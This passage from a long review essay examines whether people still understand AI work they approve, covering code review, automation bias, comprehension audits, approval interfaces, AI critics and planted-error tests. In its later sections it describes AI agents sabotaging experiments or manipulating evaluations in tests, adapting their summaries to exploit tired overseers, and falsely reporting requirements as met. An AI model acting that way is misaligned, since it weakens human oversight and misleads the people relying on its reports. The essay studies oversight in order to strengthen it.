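| Lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

For pull requests without detected AI use, comments per line fell by 54%, but comments per pull request fell by only 24%. The rest of the decline comes from pull requests getting longer. If the extra lines needed as much scrutiny as the old ones, reviewers were spreading slightly less attention over much more code. But the study counted every changed line, including automatically generated files that nobody would normally read. If agents add many such files, comments per line would fall even if reviewers read everything important as carefully as before.

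Fewer comments also don't necessarily mean less understanding. A reviewer may understand a change fully and have nothing to add, while another may suggest a better variable name without knowing what the code does. An AI reviewer or the author's own agent may already have fixed some of the problems that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive" of reduced attention and warn that stable figures wouldn't prove good understanding either. But they cite earlier research that found participation in code review predicts fewer defects after release, so a large fall in participation is a reason to look more closely.

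The evidence is stronger for accounts that submit code in bulk. The researchers identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, the active ones averaged about 550 each, or nearly nine every working day. Humans reviewed only about 20% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, compared with roughly half in early 2024. The fall was smaller in repositories that were active throughout the study, where the share was still 44%. The researchers didn't classify the content, so some of these accounts may submit routine updates that need no review. But when nobody else reviewed a change, any human understanding of it had to come from the person running the account.

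Open-source code also differs from the private code of AI companies. Contributors may hide their use of AI, and companies may check code in ways that leave no public comments.

### Code that its own author can't explain

A developer who understands a change well could make up for a hurried reviewer. That is less likely when an AI wrote the code and the developer is new to the tools it uses. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment with the Trio programming library mentioned earlier. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though InfoQ described them as junior engineers. None had used Trio before.

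Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 people to do two programming tasks, half with an AI assistant and half without. One task was to write a timer that keeps printing while other parts of the program run, and the other was to fetch records and handle any that were missing. Everyone had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for the two tasks. The assistant was based on GPT-4o and could see the participant's code. Participants then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain concepts. According to Anthropic, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

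The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned it by making mistakes and fixing them. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group.

They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
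|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

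Six people had the AI assistant write their code. The two who then asked about the code scored 86%, while the four who didn't scored 39%. Those who asked took about four and a half minutes longer. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores, so effort alone doesn't seem to produce understanding.

The groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so only the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups shows that access to AI lowered scores. That comparison covers only learning something new within an hour. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly cover people who are still learning, while usage data mostly come from skilled workers. An engineer who has maintained a system for ten years could accept AI-written changes to it and still understand them well. The result applies more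 directly when an agent brings in a method or library that the approver has never used. Even experienced engineers can expect this to happen often.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Volume can have the same effect when approvals lead to deaths. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. The report relied on anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers. According to that testimony, an officer might spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

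The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because there are no public records of how long officers spent on each decision. But both accounts could be partly true, since analysts may not have had time to carry out the examinations the rules required.

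If the officers' account is accurate, their approval did depend on what the system showed them, but only on the target's sex. The check would stop a strike if the system had marked a woman, but it would miss every man the system had wrongly marked, however careful the officer was.

People can fail to check an automated system even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* uses "automation bias" to mean the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which students operated a simple flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

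The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Only one student followed none. The aid also failed to mention six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Yet students with the aid handled more events correctly overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was usually right. An organisation that tracked only the overall result would conclude that the aid had helped, and would not notice that people had become worse at catching its mistakes.

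### What the rules ask of the person who approves

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. This requirement was originally due to take effect for most such systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for many of them.

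Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. The article is also about understanding the system rather than each decision. A recruiter may know that a screening tool is unreliable for applicants with unusual careers and still approve 200 rejections without checking which applicants had one. Designing a system so that people can understand it also doesn't show that anyone does.

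A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, says that AI should be unable to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Under that wording, a person who clicks "approve" on an unread change to a training program has given explicit approval. Bodkin and colleagues argue that counting such a click as approval would defeat the statement's purpose, so they read it as requiring people to understand what they approve.

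Some older professions already test people as well as products. American regulators license the operators of nuclear power plants, and European law requires a qualified person to certify batches of medicine. Bodkin and colleagues found no published scheme for leading AI developers that requires people to show that they understand the work before it continues. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

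### How a comprehension audit would work

Lin and colleagues use the term "cognitive integrity threshold" for the least understanding a person needs to oversee AI work. They want institutions to specify, for each role, what the person must still understand, how to test that understanding without AI, and what would count as failure. A hospital might require doctors to be able to work out the possible diagnoses themselves, and test them on patient charts with planted errors. Failure would include accepting a flawed recommendation in an emergency. Lin and colleagues say that if people in a role can't meet the threshold, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the role or move the responsibility elsewhere, because otherwise the person is there only to take the blame.

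Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would turn this idea into a procedure for AI companies. Auditors would work inside a company for months, with access to its code, documents and planned releases. They would choose contributions to examine, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution might consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result would answer for all of it, even if AI did nearly everything.

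The auditors would choose some contributions because they are important or show warning signs, such as a rapid rise in code with few review comments. They would choose others at random. If a share p of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 25% of contributions deserve to fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% do, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. These figures assume that an audit always recognises a lack of understanding. If it did so only half the time, 17 audits would find a failure about 90% of the time when 25% of contributions deserved to fail. Even with a perfect test, 17 passes in a row would not show that failures are rare, because this would happen about 5% of the time if 16% of contributions deserved to fail.

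The team would learn of the audit only shortly before the meeting, so they couldn't study the work first. The meeting would resemble an oral thesis defence and last perhaps 90 minutes. Team members could use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or produce an answer. They would have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They would also have to say when an answer relied on something they had learned after approving the work.

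The depth of understanding required depends on the topic:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI models. Contributors would have to explain the program that trains a model, but they wouldn't have to explain the trained model's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

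Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the test with an invented case, which they drafted with an AI model. A team has built a program that runs many training experiments, scores them and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Its members explain the overall design well. The auditor then asks what happens when an experiment stops early, and the team leader says the program excludes it. But the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody on the team knows whether that has already happened, and the team fails. Every change had passed its tests and been reviewed. A single question about the design would not have revealed the gap.

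In the other invented case, an engineer can't justify the decision to discard a strange test result but can explain what might have caused the result and what they did next. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. The audit tests only whether people understand their work, so a company would still need other checks on its quality.

A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. A team fails if it has even one critical gap, and failure pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases. The pause lasts until the team fixes the problem and the auditors confirm the fix. Teams can appeal, but any restrictions stay in force during the appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals wouldn't face discipline, because people who fear punishment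 have a reason to hide what they don't know.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the executives or officials who decide whether to deploy a system. Each would explain in writing why their understanding is sufficient, supported by tests of whether they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. The list could be useful even without the tests, because an ordinary signature doesn't record the signer's doubts. The paper includes tests for a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken them yet.

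### The price of passing

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. This excludes the time to train the auditors and arrange their access. The work would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

The larger drawback is the time people would need in order to pass. In the invented example at the start of this section, the developer would have to leave two-thirds of the changes waiting, or the company would have to hire three times as many reviewers. An audit penalises a company for approving work unread, but the company still has to choose between delaying changes and hiring more reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies racing to build better AI would therefore have a strong reason to weaken the standard. They think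 the best protection would be mandatory rules for all competing companies.

A company might answer that AI should do the reviewing instead. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, an AI classifier caught far more of them than people did. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review is no substitute until someone shows that it is adequate. Who is right depends on whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. If their mistakes are largely independent, adding AI reviewers could reduce errors more cheaply than training people to understand everything. But if they share a flaw with that AI, they may all approve the same mistake, and only someone who understands the work may be able to notice it.

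Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check their work more carefully. They cite experiments from 1996 by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her team, which linked a sense of accountability to more checking. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), from the same team, also reports benefits among people who perceived themselves as accountable. But in a flight simulation with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who *felt* accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. An audit imposes accountability from outside, so the pilot study gives some reason to doubt that an audit alone would change people's habits.

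People could also try to pass without having understood the work when they approved it. The short notice makes cramming harder, and follow-up questions can expose a rehearsed answer. The ban on AI help would need enforcement. In an early trial of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. They were paid online workers, and cheating would be harder in front of an auditor.

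The rule that only one member of the team has to understand each important aspect is reasonable for large projects, which no single person can know in full, but it has a subtler weakness. A company could have one engineer study the work closely while someone else approves it without reading it. The team would pass because the engineer understands the work, even though the approval didn't depend on that understanding. Auditors could catch this by asking the person who approved a change what they knew at the time and whom they had consulted.

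No company has tried a comprehension audit, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades or whether teams that pass make fewer serious mistakes. The proposed pilot would have two auditors grade separately and aim for at least 90% agreement. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the grades are right, because the same fluent answer could impress both auditors. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the pilot found few gaps, it couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to reveal what they didn't know.

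A pilot could test whether the audit detects understanding by including people whose understanding the organisers already know. Some engineers could present work they built themselves, and others could present unfamiliar work after preparing for an hour with an AI summary. If auditors who didn't know who was in which group gave both groups similar grades, passing the audit would be no better evidence of understanding than the original approval.

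## Interfaces that ask for more than a click

A comprehension audit tests what people understand long after they approved the work. Other proposals change the approval step itself by explaining the output, asking the person a question, or giving them help from another AI. Any of these can make people more confident without making them better at catching errors.

### Explanations shown with the output

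In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help on three kinds of question that people and the AI answered about equally well. The help made people more accurate, but adding explanations to the AI's answers didn't improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong, so they don't seem to have helped people tell good answers from bad ones.

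Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. On this account, an explanation helps when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem. A line drawn through a maze helps more than a paragraph about how carefully the AI considered each turning, because anyone can see whether the line crosses a wall.

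Reducing the effort needed to check an agent's work is harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists every step it takes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In one study, participants directed an AI agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent recorded its steps, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

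The researchers then tried three shorter displays. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between displays, which may explain part of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread one page.

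In the final study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | With checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
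| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people accepted two more correct answers. They approved as many wrong answers as before and felt surer about them. With only 12 participants, the time saved could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance. Participants could also search the web and often redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit.

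The checklist probably failed to expose errors because the researchers based it on the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. Explanations drawn from an agent's account can repeat its mistakes and make them easier to believe.

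The list of assumptions is more promising. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. The user knows whether that is true, and a single line is enough to raise the question. Such a list shows people what could make the answer wrong, which is part of understanding it. But it can't include assumptions that the agent fails to identify.

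### Questions before the approve button

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think about a decision before they make it. The best-known test with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In one design, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked. The 199 participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations.

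People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. They take time, because answering before seeing the AI's answer means doing the task oneself. That is reasonable for a diagnosis or a short factual question but makes little sense for a 700-line code change, where writing one's own version first would remove the reason for using an agent.

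In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version on the plans that AI systems write before carrying out a task. They had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as an analysis of product reviews. Three of the plans contained deliberate errors that carried over into the drafts: one had a wrong step, another lacked a necessary step and the third included irrelevant steps.

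Participants first judged whether the output was ready to use. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the output again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for any mention of the error.

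The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, and the group that imagined a failed step accepted the most. That difference was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", and a developer needs that comparison to decide whether to add a question at all.

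A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In that analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. People also did better on the tasks that contained errors, whereas in the raw figures they did worse. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had mixed up accurate and inaccurate feedback, in which case the adjusted result would be good evidence that the assumptions question helps. As published, the study doesn't show whether it does.

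People's ratings of the exercises didn't reflect what worked. Those who did both exercises gave them higher helpfulness ratings than those who did only one, but weren't detectably better than the control group at catching errors.

The questions in this experiment also had no wrong answers. Participants could pick an assumption from a short list, and any choice let them continue. A stricter question would have an answer that the software can check, such as which of four folders a command will delete. A person who can't answer it doesn't understand the request. But someone who answers such a question a hundred times a day will probably learn to find the answer without thinking about the command, so these questions best suit rare and serious actions.

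### Help from a second AI

Another AI can examine the output and tell the person what is wrong with it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, which is direct evidence that approvals used in training can be mistaken.

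A critique makes checking easy because it identifies a fault and its location. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, but caught only about as many real bugs, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used. The judges couldn't read the passage but could see quotations that the system had checked against it. They chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one.

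Making the debaters more persuasive also helped judges find the truth, whereas training a single model to be convincing misled people in Wen's experiment. The difference is probably that each debater had an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes. An earlier study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), supports this explanation. Judges were right 84% of the time when two people argued for opposite answers and 74% of the time when they heard a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

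In a 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues, people read a written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The arguments didn't make them more accurate, but passages selected from the text did. Debate may therefore work less well where nobody can quote decisive evidence, as when two agents disagree about which design will be easier to maintain in five years.

The main objection to all this help is that the approver ends up trusting a second machine instead of the first. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 500 of 1,000 faulty programs, and a critic catches 800. If the reviewer also finds half of the faults the critic missed, the two together catch 900. If the reviewer instead assumes the code is fine whenever the critic finds nothing, they catch 800. The critic helps in both cases, but in the second the reviewer's approval means only that the critic found nothing.

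An experiment can tell these cases apart by measuring how often people catch errors that the second AI missed. Anthropic's study of dangerous commands allows a rough version of this test, although its testers didn't see the classifier's verdicts. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier would have allowed. People who see an approving verdict may look even less carefully.

An AI critique supports a rejection better than an approval. Someone who rejects a program because the critic found a fault on line 40 can read that line and understand the reason, while someone who approves it because the critic found nothing has no such reason to examine. Critics built on the models of late 2026 probably miss fewer errors than those of 2024, so trusting them is more sensible, but people get less practice at finding the errors that critics miss.

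### Planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to measure whether people are still catching them, as Anthropic did once with each of its testers. If it repeats this during normal work, it can see whether attention is declining.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain that real threats in baggage are rare, so many airports project stored images of threats, such as guns or bombs, onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Many countries require this practice, which also helps identify screeners who miss too many threats. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe how screeners learn immediately whether they found a planted image, missed one, or raised an alarm when there was none.

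A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 70%, but 20 items are too few to say much. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval is (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, or 48% to 85%. The reviewer might normally miss anywhere from about half of such errors to about one in seven.

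| Planted errors | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 80 | 56 | 70% | 59–79% |
| 320 | 224 | 70% | 65–75% |

Halving the width of the interval around a reviewer's detection rate takes about four times as many planted errors. About 80 are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Detecting a decline takes more. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 50%, an organisation needs about 90 planted errors before the fall and another 90 after it.

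A developer who sees 100 permission prompts a day, one of them planted, would take 16 working weeks to see the 80 planted prompts needed. Planting five a day would shorten this to about three weeks, but it would make dangerous commands seem much more common than they are. People look harder when they expect danger, as the players of the browser game did. Frequent planting might therefore keep people alert, but the measured rate would apply only while the planting continued. A company could instead pool results from a team to get a quick estimate for the team, but not for any one member.

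Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the reviewer. They call such misses direct evidence of degraded judgment, but a single miss is weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors when alert and 40% when tired, and is tired 20% of the time. After one miss, the probability that the reviewer is tired rises from 20% to 43%. After two misses in a row, it is 69%. One miss may justify something as minor as a ten-minute break, but not retraining.

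Measuring sensitivity also requires the rate of false alarms, which is harder to measure in real work than in an experiment. If a developer refuses a command that nobody planted, the command may still have been dangerous, so someone has to examine a sample of these refusals to see which were false alarms.

Planted errors that are too obvious make people seem better at catching errors than they are, and people can learn to recognise any that look different from real ones. Airports have long used the method, but it is still unclear how well it works. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a doctoral thesis, describes the reliability and validity of the data as poorly researched and not confirmed. It also notes that the European Union lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance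 changes over time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure for organisations that use AI to do AI research. In a test environment, an AI would follow instructions to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate evaluation results. The organisation would report the percentage of these attempts that its oversight caught. The paper rates the measure's feasibility as low to moderate, because the test environment has to resemble real work. The percentage would include attempts caught by automatic monitors as well as by people, so a high score wouldn't show that any person had understood what they approved.

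### What overseers asked for

Researchers created most of these designs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) instead had people oversee an AI and then design their own interface. The 12 participants, in four groups of three, were computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

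Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. They preferred to focus on certain answers, such as those with full marks or no marks, or those from students who had narrowly failed. One participant looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and found the work more satisfying than the rest of the group did.

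Participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, how the AI had reached its marks and where it tended to go wrong. They wanted their work to make a difference to students, and they wanted to discuss odd cases with other people. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers. Some also wanted to talk to the AI as if it were a colleague, though the researchers warn that a humanlike AI could increase bias and overreliance.

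Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and kept only one for finishing the whole task, because they thought a button beside every answer would draw them back into grading everything. This is sensible when they have 15 seconds per answer. It also produces a less misleading record, since 82 separate approvals would suggest that someone had judged 82 answers. Even a single approval is misleading, though, unless the record also lists which answers the person read.

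Several groups wanted to see the AI's confidence, and one participant would have started with the marks it was least sure of. That would point reviewers to many errors but miss those the AI makes confidently. Also checking a few randomly chosen answers in each batch would help catch those errors and give an estimate of how often the AI's marks are wrong.

The designs were paper sketches, and nobody has tested whether people catch more errors with them. Participants had little experience of AI grading and did the task only once, so they couldn't say what would become tiring after a month. Faas and colleagues studied motivation as well as error detection. An interface can improve one without the other, although people who feel useless have little reason to keep looking for mistakes.

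### Agents that weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further, arguing that supervising AI agents, as developers now design them, gradually weakens the abilities it requires. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about lost practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge did about industrial automation in 1983. She also argued that operators lose track of what the machine is doing, which leaves them least prepared when it fails.

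Some evidence that relying on AI erodes skill comes from medicine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a 2025 study of colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of these procedures before their centres introduced AI, and in about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. The evidence on AI agents in particular is thinner, and the paper relies partly on blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment. Loss of skill is plausible for people who used to do the work themselves. It matters less for users who never had the skill, who may instead fail to acquire it.

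The paper adds that training agents on approvals could make this worse. If tired people approve plans whose summaries are confident and easy to skim, agents may learn to write more summaries like that, which would make later plans easier to approve without thinking. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

The paper divides its remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders could have people record their own view before they see the agent's, ask what an approval assumes, offer several options instead of one, and group related actions into a single review. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding people for the volume they approve. They could also make sure that the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval.

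Other proposals would monitor the overseer. If someone reviews faster over time while approving the same share of outputs, their attention may be fading. They may also have become more skilled, since a developer who sees the same test command for the fiftieth time should need less time to review it. The authors acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. Someone who knows their employer tracks review time can leave the review window open longer than they spend reading.

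Two of the monitoring proposals are new and untested. One would track whether people ask for more information when more is at stake. The other would track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could be a sign that the agent is adapting to weak oversight. Both are measurable but could mislead, since an expert may not need more information and an agent may write shorter summaries because a tired user asked for them.

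The paper tests none of its proposals, alone or together. Its authors expect several mechanisms to work better than one, and point out that breaks, job rotation and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgment at the time. That is an advantage over questions at the moment of approval, which a tired person can answer carelessly. But rest won't help someone who can't tell what a script does, and programming practice won't help someone with 27 changes to approve in three hours.

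One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. The authors reply that a search engine returns something the user can evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a series of actions whose effects haven't happened yet. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. To test whether they do, a study would have to follow the same overseers for months and measure whether they get better or worse at catching planted errors.

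Another objection is that training on human preferences will eventually make agents safe enough to need little supervision. The authors answer that such training can itself reward an agent for weakening oversight. They would therefore use approvals only if someone regularly checked them against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the agent. A developer could do this by planting errors and giving less weight to approvals from periods when people missed many of them.
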